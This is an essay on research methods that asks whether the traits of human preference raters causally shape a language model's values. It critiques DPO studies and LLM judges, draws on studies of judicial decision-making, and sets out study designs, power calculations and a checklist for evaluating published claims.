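| | Warm answer | Cold answer | Warm rated higher | Tie | Cold rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict raters | 3, 4 or 5 | 2, 3 or 4 | 6 in 9 | 2 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
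| Generous raters | 4, 5 or 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | 5 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 1 in 9 |

The calculation assumes that different people rated the two answers, which must nearly always have been true. Even if every prompt in the pool had five answers, a participant's five random items would have had only about a 2% chance of including two answers to the same prompt. So most pairs reflect a difference between two raters as well as between two answers.

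The generous group produces fewer usable pairs, and a slightly larger share of them have the preference reversed, so a model trained on them would learn less. Training on emotional-awareness ratings from the full dataset raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models, so a model that learned less would score lower. The same reasoning fits the gender result, because women rated toxicity more strictly and their labels reduced it more. In all three comparisons, the stricter group's models moved further in the intended direction.

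But the ceiling effect is probably too small to be the whole explanation. In the table, the generous group loses only one correct pair in nine by rating a full point higher, and the real differences in generosity were smaller than a point. The difference of 0.049 between liberals' and conservatives' models is more than half of the 0.083 gained from training at all.

Raters' generosity would matter more if the researchers had used a fixed cut-off to turn each rating into an acceptance or a rejection. Suppose strict raters accept 80% of warm answers and 20% of cold ones, while generous raters accept 90% and 50%. If the pool has equal numbers of each kind of answer, 80% of the answers the strict group accepts are warm, compared with 64% for the generous group. A model trained to produce accepted answers would then be colder if its raters were more generous. The paper's general rule is that the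 better-rated answer is preferred, which suggests that the researchers compared ratings instead of applying a cut-off. But the description of the dataset that kept every rating refers to each rater's own accept or reject judgement, which could mean either method.

The toxicity results count against any explanation in which the generous group's models simply learned less. Training on emotional awareness also made models less toxic, by about 0.146 in the full dataset. If liberals' labels had taught the models that much more, those models should also have been roughly 0.08 less toxic than the conservatives' models. The researchers found no significant difference in toxicity by politics or race (p = 0.50 and 0.88, respectively).

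The groups may instead have preferred different answers. If conservatives gave their extra points mainly to answers written in the voice of a Republican voter, DPO would train a model to imitate that voice, which GPT-4o-mini might not rate as emotionally aware. This would be a real effect of the raters' opinions, and by conservatives' own standards the model might even have become more emotionally aware. Breaking down each group's ratings by the instruction that produced each answer would help test this. So would comparing each group's model with the model before DPO, since a model that learned less should still have improved.

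### A model as the judge

The outcome therefore depends on whose idea of emotional awareness GPT-4o-mini applies. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Even at 85%, GPT-4o-mini disagrees with the experts on 15 answers in 100, while the differences between groups are about five in 100. If GPT-4o-mini tended to mark down blunt answers that people would consider caring, and one group's model wrote more of them, that bias could account for the whole difference.

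This concern applies to errors that depend on style, because training on different labels is likely to change style. Random errors would instead shrink the differences, as misclassified raters shrink a gap between groups. The participants would have been the most informative judges. If conservatives and liberals had rated both groups' models without knowing which was which, the researchers could have seen whether each group preferred the model trained on its own labels.

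### Rater groups compared with other choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the toxicity ratings, while using all the raters. These choices often changed toxicity by more than the 0.035 that separated women's and men's models:

| Training data | Change from the untrained models |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | −0.229 |
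| Ratings reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| Majority rating for each item | −0.158 |
| Only items with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between using women's and men's labels. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The quantity of data can't be the only reason for the gain. Keeping every rating supplies about three times as many labels as keeping one per item, but averaging also leaves one per item and works almost as well. The poor result for unanimous items is less informative, because that dataset was smaller and unanimity may be most common on items that teach the model little.

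The training algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained on both qualities together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by only 0.020. The group differences could still be real, but a study has to process both groups' ratings in exactly the same way, because even a different rule for ties could produce a difference as large as the one attributed to gender.

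### National values in neutral conversations

A smaller experiment, published informally, tested whether raters' national values can reach a model through conversations unrelated to those values. The researchers used unguided conversations from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, leaving out those in which participants set out to discuss their values or something controversial. They made about 600 preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scored answers for each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico). They then used DPO to train a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for each country.

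To test for national values, the researchers asked each model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in the four countries. Similarity scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated each model's own-country advantage, which was its similarity to its raters' country minus its average similarity to the other three. The advantage was +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean. All four confidence intervals included zero, and the researchers concluded that they had no reliable evidence of transfer.

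The measure could easily have produced a false positive. All four models matched American and British opinion best, so the calculation gives those two countries' models higher scores whatever the raters did. If the four models were identical, with similarities of 0.74 to the United States and the United Kingdom, 0.70 to Chile and 0.71 to Mexico, the American and British models would each have an advantage of +0.023, the Mexican model −0.017 and the Chilean model −0.030. These are almost exactly the values the researchers found.

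A better comparison holds the country fixed and varies the model. The model trained on British raters' labels matched Chilean opinion better than the one trained on Chileans' labels, by 0.0024. That difference is too small to matter, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if raters' values transferred to the model.

The researchers also looked for differences in style between the American and British models, using 290 texts written in response to 30 neutral prompts. Three of 22 features differed reliably, where one would be expected by chance. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. A classifier that used these features to identify the model was right 52.7% of the time, which the researchers describe as barely above chance. With 290 texts the standard error is about 3 points, so the result is compatible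 with no difference in style.

This null result is weak evidence against transfer in general. The model was tiny, the training set was small, and the researchers did not show that the same procedure could detect an effect with political conversations. Without that test, a reader can't tell whether the labels didn't carry the raters' values or the training was too weak to pass them on. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because PRISM participants chose their own topics, so even an unguided conversation can turn to politics.

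### Labels with a known lean

Training can move a model towards a country's values when the labels express those values strongly enough. *PLURAL* (Agarwal et al., 2026) presents a preference dataset derived from an international values survey and designed to preserve differences both between and within countries. Training on it reduced the average error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values.

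This is good evidence for the later links in the chain, from labels to behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the first link, because the national differences came from answers to survey questions about values, not from raters judging ordinary items. The contrast with the PRISM experiment is what one would expect if the content of the items determines how much raters' values affect their labels, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

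Researchers can also add a known amount of bias to the labels and measure its effect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes such an experiment with hiring recommendations. A dose of 0 leaves the original preferences unchanged, and a dose of 1 makes every preference favour the stereotypical recommendation. Reward models trained at each dose then select the answers used to train a language model, which is tested on new hiring cases and on film recommendations to see whether the bias spreads. Knowing how the trained model's bias changes with the dose would help researchers interpret studies of real raters. If two groups' labels differ about as much as labels at doses of 0 and 0.05, and a dose of 0.05 barely changes the trained model, a large difference between the groups' models probably has another cause.

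Instead of training one model per group, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a single model with raters' traits. Its predictions improved on all the tasks, whereas telling an untrained model the traits had inconsistent effects. Without the comparison with rater numbers, that improvement might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had learned what each group thinks. The group-trained models in Ali and colleagues' study need an equivalent check, because a model trained on 138 people's labels may have learned what those 138 people had in common by chance.

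## Designing a study that could show a causal effect

The experiment by Ali and colleagues had only one set of raters per group. A better study would give both groups the same items, train models on each group's labels, and repeat the comparison with new raters. That is expensive, and cheaper designs can still answer narrower questions. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the options are:

| Design | What it can identify | What it assumes |
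|---|---|---|
| Regression on existing labels | An adjusted label difference | The records cover everything that affected both who got an item and how they labelled it |
| Natural experiment, such as a change of vendor | The effect of the change on labels, or on the model | Nothing else that matters changed at the same time |
| Every rater rates every item | The label difference on those items | The raters are typical of their groups, and long sessions don't alter their judgement |
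| Random assignment of items to raters | The label difference across a large bank of items | The assignment was really random, and raters finish what they get |
| Retraining on two groups' labels for the same items | The pool effect for one base model and one set of instructions | There are enough separate pools, and the developer processes their labels identically |
| Factorial study | How the pool effect varies with instructions and base model | There are enough pools in every combination |

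### Using labels that already exist

A regression costs almost nothing, but it can adjust only for differences that the developer recorded.

A change of vendor can give better evidence, because its date is usually unrelated to any particular item. Suppose a company moves its Spanish-language work from a vendor in Mexico to one in Spain but keeps its Portuguese vendor. The share of cautious choices then rises from 60% to 66% in Spanish and from 60% to 64% in Portuguese. The new vendor can't have caused the Portuguese rise, so a reasonable estimate of its effect is 2 percentage points, not 6. This assumes that the Spanish share would have risen as much as the Portuguese share without the change. The assumption fails if the company also rewrote its Spanish instructions for the new vendor, which is quite likely because a new contract is a natural time to do so.

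Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in labels around events such as new instructions, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. If two of these events happen in the same week, researchers can't separate their effects by date. When one vendor replaces another, it helps if both work from the same queue for a few weeks before the handover.

Even a clean change of vendor gives a study only one change to learn from. Raters at one vendor share managers, training and schedules, so their labels may move together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200. If the correlation between members of a cluster is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters. The estimated effect of changing vendors also reflects everything else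 about the vendor, including its pay and quality checks, and not just its workers' opinions.

### Giving both groups the same items

If every rater rates every item, differences between items can't explain a difference between groups. *PluriHarms* and DICES-350 both used this design. Raters' time limits how many items it can cover. At a minute per item, 350 items take nearly six hours, and a training set may need tens of thousands of items.

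In a larger study, a computer can randomly assign each rater items from a common bank, so that the two groups' items are similar on average, even in features that nobody thought to record.

This balances the items that raters get, but not necessarily the items they label. Suppose each group gets 1,000 items, 100 of them about religion, and group A skips 60 of those. Religion then makes up about 4% of A's labels and 10% of B's. Researchers can forbid skipping or count each skip as a result. They should be just as careful about dropping ties, since a tie is also a choice the rater made.

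*Trading Diversity?* (Copus, Hübert and Pellaton, 2024) describes the same mistake in research on judges. Many studies leave out lawsuits that settled, although the choice of judge may affect whether a lawsuit settles. If defendants settle quickly when they draw a judge known to favour plaintiffs, leaving out settlements removes much of that judge's effect.

Researchers should also check that the assignment was random. Copus and colleagues point out that US district courts typically assign cases at random only within a division of the court, so they compared cases filed in the same division and year. They dropped the types of case they suspected were not randomly assigned and tested whether the rest had been. A labelling queue might similarly be random only within one language and one week. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes tests for random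 assignment in studies that rely on differences between judges.

### Why random assignment doesn't isolate a trait

If researchers randomly assign items to groups of raters and train a model on each group's labels, they can estimate a pool effect. They can't estimate a trait effect this way, because they have randomised which items a rater gets, not the rater's age, sex or nationality. Researchers who study judges have faced the same limit for longer.

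In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) studied US federal appeals courts, which assign judges to three-member panels more or less at random. They asked whether women vote differently from men, and whether men vote differently when a woman is on the panel. They treated only the second question as causal, following the rule of "no causation without manipulation", because a court could have assigned a male judge different colleagues but not a different sex.

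In 12 of 13 areas of law, they found no difference between male and female judges, or between men who sat with a woman and men who did not. In sex discrimination cases, women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to side with the person alleging discrimination, and men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when they sat with a woman. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalysed these cases by comparing panels only with others from the same circuit and period, and found that sitting with a woman had an effect of similar size.

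Whether female judges decide differently can also become a causal question if the unit is the case instead of the judge. Copus and colleagues used 264,889 civil rights cases and 545 judges to estimate how assigning a case to a woman or a judge of colour changed the outcome, compared with assigning it to a white man appointed by a president of the same party. This effect is close to a pool effect, with cases in place of items. They also accounted for each judge deciding many cases.

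The study found that assigning a case to a woman or a judge of colour made no significant difference among judges appointed by Democrats. Among those appointed by Republicans, it made a settlement 2.2 points less likely and a win for the defendant 1.2 points more likely. In civil rights cases, a win for the defendant is usually the conservative outcome.

Copus and colleagues suggest that female Republican judges are more conservative because Republican presidents took advantage of Democratic senators' wish for a diverse judiciary to get more conservative nominees confirmed. They don't conclude that being a woman makes a Republican judge more conservative, since the difference could come from how presidents chose these judges.

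Suppose a labelling firm recruits men through a general test and women mainly from an earlier project on online abuse. The women's labels may be stricter, and a developer who hires more women through this firm may get a stricter model. This effect of the annotator pool would be real, but it might disappear if the developer hired women through another firm.

### Matching on education and country

To better estimate a trait's effect, researchers often match raters, comparing members of the two groups who have the same education or live in the same country. Matching can test whether another difference between the groups explains the result. If the gap between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings disappears once both pools of raters contain the same share of Germans, the original gap may have been due to country.

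Matching can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Copus and colleagues give an invented example in which women rule for plaintiffs 5 points more often than men with the same ideology (65% against 60% among liberal judges, and 30% against 25% among conservative ones). But if only 20% of the women are liberal, compared with 40% of the men, women rule for plaintiffs 37% of the time overall and men 39%. Anyone who wants to know what happens when a court assigns more cases to women needs the overall figures, as does a developer deciding which annotators to hire.

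The order of events also matters. Boyd and colleagues call their matched comparison of male and female judges descriptive because a judge's ideology and career come after her sex. The same problem arises with raters' age and education.

Matched people can also be unusual for their group. Matching Nigerian and American raters on income would compare rich Nigerians with poor Americans, and matching them on country of residence would compare Nigerians who have emigrated with Americans. Matching also shrinks the sample, since many people have no counterpart. In Boyd and colleagues' comparison of men and women in sex discrimination cases, matching cut the data from 1,245 votes to 590.

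Their results for those cases also varied with the method of adjustment. Without adjustment, men sided with the person alleging discrimination about 34% of the time and women about 44%. A regression that controlled for ideology and other factors found no significant difference (p = 0.16), while matching found a gap of about 10 points. The unadjusted comparison in their appendix had already shown this gap, although Boyd and colleagues present it as one that only matching could reveal. A study of raters should choose its matching variables in advance and report the unmatched pool effect before the matched one.

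### Randomising the task and then training models

*Annotation Sensitivity* is a precedent for combining random assignment with training. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 American annotators to the five versions of their tweet-labelling task. In each version, three annotators labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained separate classifiers on each version's labels, training each one 10 times with different random seeds.

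The share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% between versions. On a common test set, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. Annotators were randomly assigned to versions, so the opinions they already held should not have differed systematically between versions. The researchers also compared the annotators' demographics and found no meaningful imbalance.

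A study of rater groups would keep the task the same and train a separate model on each group's labels. Since researchers can't assign raters to a demographic group, they would randomly assign the items instead. Influence functions could help them choose which labels to examine, but they would still need to retrain the models.

For each version, the study ran 10 seeds but used only one pool of about 180 annotators, a weakness later studies should avoid. Some of the 3-point range in accuracy may be due to which people happened to be in each pool, and more seeds would not reveal this. The data are public, so someone could split each version's annotators at random, retrain on each half and see how much the classifiers differ.

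### How many pools a study needs

Suppose researchers want to compare two groups of raters, using the same 100-question test of a model's values as in the earlier examples. Models trained on different pools from the same group vary with a standard deviation, τ, of 3 points. Training runs on the same pool with different seeds vary with a standard deviation, s, of 2 points. If each group has K pools and the researchers train R models on each pool, the standard error of the pool effect is

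√(2(τ² / K + s² / (KR)))

With one pool per group and 10 seeds, the researchers can measure only the variation between seeds. They would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 2² / 10), or 0.9, and a difference of 4 points would look like overwhelming evidence. The true standard error is 4.3, so chance alone would produce a difference of 4 points or more about 36% of the time.

The last column in this table is the smallest true effect that each plan would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level, which is about 2.8 standard errors:

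| Pools per group | Runs per pool | Total runs | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 4.3 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 160 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The figure for a single pool per group is theoretical, because researchers with only one pool per group could not know their true standard error. Going from 2 to 10 runs per pool takes five times as much computing and barely lowers the detectable effect. The figure of 4.6 points for eight pools per group is also slightly too low, because the researchers have to estimate the variation from only 16 pools, which raises the detectable effect to about 5 points.

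Eight pools of 40 raters in each of the two groups would require 640 people. If each pool labels the same 5,000 items once, each person labels 125 items, and the study collects 80,000 labels. At Lambert's estimate of about $1 or more per human label, the labels would cost about $80,000 or more before any training. A study of the 3-point pool effect of age in the earlier example would need about 20 pools per group, or 1,600 people.

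Dividing each group's 320 raters into eight pools lets researchers measure their uncertainty, though each model then learns from fewer labels. If pools differ only because they contain different people, a single pool of 320 would vary by about 3/√8, or 1.1 points, and 16 runs on it would give the same standard error of 1.7. But researchers with one undivided pool per group would see only the variation between seeds and would underestimate the standard error as 0.7.

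Another way to do this is to draw many random samples from one large pool and train a model on each. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did something similar, retraining one setting five times on different random samples from the same collection of documents. A study of raters would have to sample raters and include all of each rater's labels, rather than sample individual labels.

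Researchers can't safely take τ or s from another study. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), results from DPO and a variant of it had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for a 35-billion-parameter model, which scored close to 76 in two runs and 68.7 in a third. With that much variation, detecting an effect of 3.2 points with 90% power would take about 40 runs per condition. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, since the 95% interval around 4.4 is 2.3 to 27.7. The variation also depends on the measure. In the same three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, while another measure ranged from 3% to 41%.

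### Crossing raters with instructions and base models

A factorial study varies several things at once. Raters in half of each group's pools might follow a detailed content policy while the rest use their own judgement. The researchers might also train two base models on each pool's labels. If the pool effect is 6 points when raters use their own judgement and 1 point under the policy, the policy removes most of the groups' influence. A developer could then reduce that influence by rewriting its instructions to raters, without changing whom it hires.

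Differences between pool effects are harder to detect than the pool effects themselves. With eight pools per group, each combination of group and instructions has only four pools. The average pool effect still has a standard error of 1.7, but the 5-point difference in pool effect between the two sets of instructions has a standard error of 3.3. Reducing that to 1.7 would take four times as many pools.

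Adding a base model is cheaper because the same labels can train both models. If a pool's peculiarities shift both models by the same amount, they cancel out in the difference between the two models' pool effects, and the standard error of that difference is only about 1.0. The cancellation may be incomplete because base models can respond differently to the same labels. The extra runs add no new raters, so they can't replace additional pools.

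### Controls and advance decisions

The most useful control is to split one group's raters at random, train a model on each half and compare the models. Any difference must come from the particular people or the seeds. With the invented figures above and two runs per pool, the difference between two pools from the same group would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a 4-point difference between one pool of women and one pool of men would be unremarkable.

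Researchers can also shuffle the group labels among the pools and recalculate the difference for every possible arrangement. If group has no effect, the difference in the real arrangement should not be unusual. With one pool per group there are only two arrangements, and swapping them reverses the sign, so no test is possible. Three pools per group allow 20 arrangements, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Four allow 70, which lowers that minimum to 0.03, and eight allow 12,870. The shuffling has to move whole pools, and if the researchers recruited in two countries, they should shuffle separately within each.

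Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2010) used a related method in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* to test whether judges in Cook County, Illinois, differed in how much more often they imprisoned Black defendants than white ones in felony cases. Some variation between judges would arise by chance, so they compared the real variation with the variation in simulated sentencing where race had no influence. Judges differed significantly in the racial gap in incarceration rates, but not in the gap in sentence lengths.

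The test of the model's values has to stay fixed as well. Before collecting labels, the researchers should choose the questions, the answer formats and who or what will score the answers, and name one main result. The test also needs enough questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose from 36 to 500.

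Researchers also need to show that their procedure could have found an effect, for example by retraining on labels altered to add a known bias, as in *From Constitutions to Control*.

Publishing a dated plan before the labels arrive makes these decisions credible. The plan should name the groups, the number of pools, the main outcome to be measured and the rules for excluding raters. It should also say when recruitment will stop, because researchers who keep adding pools until they find a statistically significant difference will often find one even when the groups don't really differ.

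### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the labels nor the models differ | Any pool effect on these items is too small for the study to detect | Whether altered labels moved the model |
| The labels differ but the models don't | Training lost the difference, or it was small | The reward model, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model |
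| The models differ, but no more than models from random halves of one group | Chance differences between raters or runs | More pools |
| The models differ by clearly more than that | A pool effect | Other question formats and base models |
| The models differ in the opposite direction from the labels | The models learned style, or the processing of ratings changed their meaning | Each group's opinion of both models |
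| The pool effect disappears after matching on education | Education, or something that goes with it, accounts for the effect | Whether education is itself a result of the trait |
| The pool effect appears only when raters use their own judgement | The detailed instructions suppress the groups' opinions | Which instructions the developer really used |

Finding no difference between groups' labels needs as much scrutiny as finding one. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, among 550 raters, every demographic group they recorded was about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. Under the assumptions used earlier for this dataset, the standard error for a gap between two groups of equal size would be about 1.1 points, so the study would probably have detected a gap of 3 points. But differences that cancel out don't show up in an average. If one group is 10 points more likely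 to choose the assertive action at work and 10 points less likely at home, its overall rate may match everyone else's, but a model trained on its labels would behave differently in both settings from one trained on other groups' labels. Researchers should compare groups by type of item before concluding that they agree.

### What outsiders can do

Most people who want to test a claim about a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, but they can recruit their own raters, assign them public items at random and measure how much the labels differ between demographic groups. If the groups agree on the kinds of items and instructions the developer used, the claim loses much of its support. If they disagree, the result supports only the first step of the claim, that labels differ by demographic group, and not that this difference affected the model's values.

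Outsiders can also run the full experiment on an open model. This would measure the annotator pool's effect on that model, and applying the result to a commercial model requires an argument that the items, instructions and training are similar enough. A factorial study with several base models would help with that argument. Where a company has released its base model, outsiders can check whether it already had the lean before any human feedback.

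Evidence so far suggests that language models are a poor substitute for human raters, though they would be much cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested three English labelling tasks and found that telling a model which demographic group to represent improved its match with the groups it was already biased toward and worsened its match with the rest. A simulated experiment could therefore produce a difference between groups that comes from the model's own biases. The paper advises against using such prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups.

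Comparing released models is weak evidence, even when their makers are known to use different workforces. Outsiders can check whether models differ most on emotionally charged prompts, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but they acknowledge that a company may have made its model warmer on purpose. Measures of which annotators a model resembles, such as the one by Lai and colleagues, have the same limit as other evidence of resemblance.

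Outsiders can ask companies for specific records instead of general transparency. The most useful would be a random code for each rater, the rater's broad demographic group, the items each rater saw, the date and version of the instructions, and how the queue assigned items. A company could also run the retraining itself and let an independent group choose the rater pools and the outcome test in advance.

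### A checklist for published claims

1. Is the claim about resemblance, a label difference, a pool effect or a trait effect, and is the evidence of the same kind?
2. Did the raters in question label data for this model, and what share of them reported their traits?
3. Did both groups rate the same items under the same instructions, or get their items at random?
4. How many people were in each group, and did the analysis count people instead of labels?
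5. Did anyone train separate models on the two groups' labels and keep everything else the same?
6. How many separate pools did each group have? With only one, the finding is about those particular people.
7. Was the difference between groups larger than the difference between random halves of one group?
8. Did the researchers choose the groups and the outcome test before they saw the labels?
9. Does the result hold when the order or format of the test questions changes?
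10. If the claim is about the trait itself, what did the researchers match on, and what was the result without matching?
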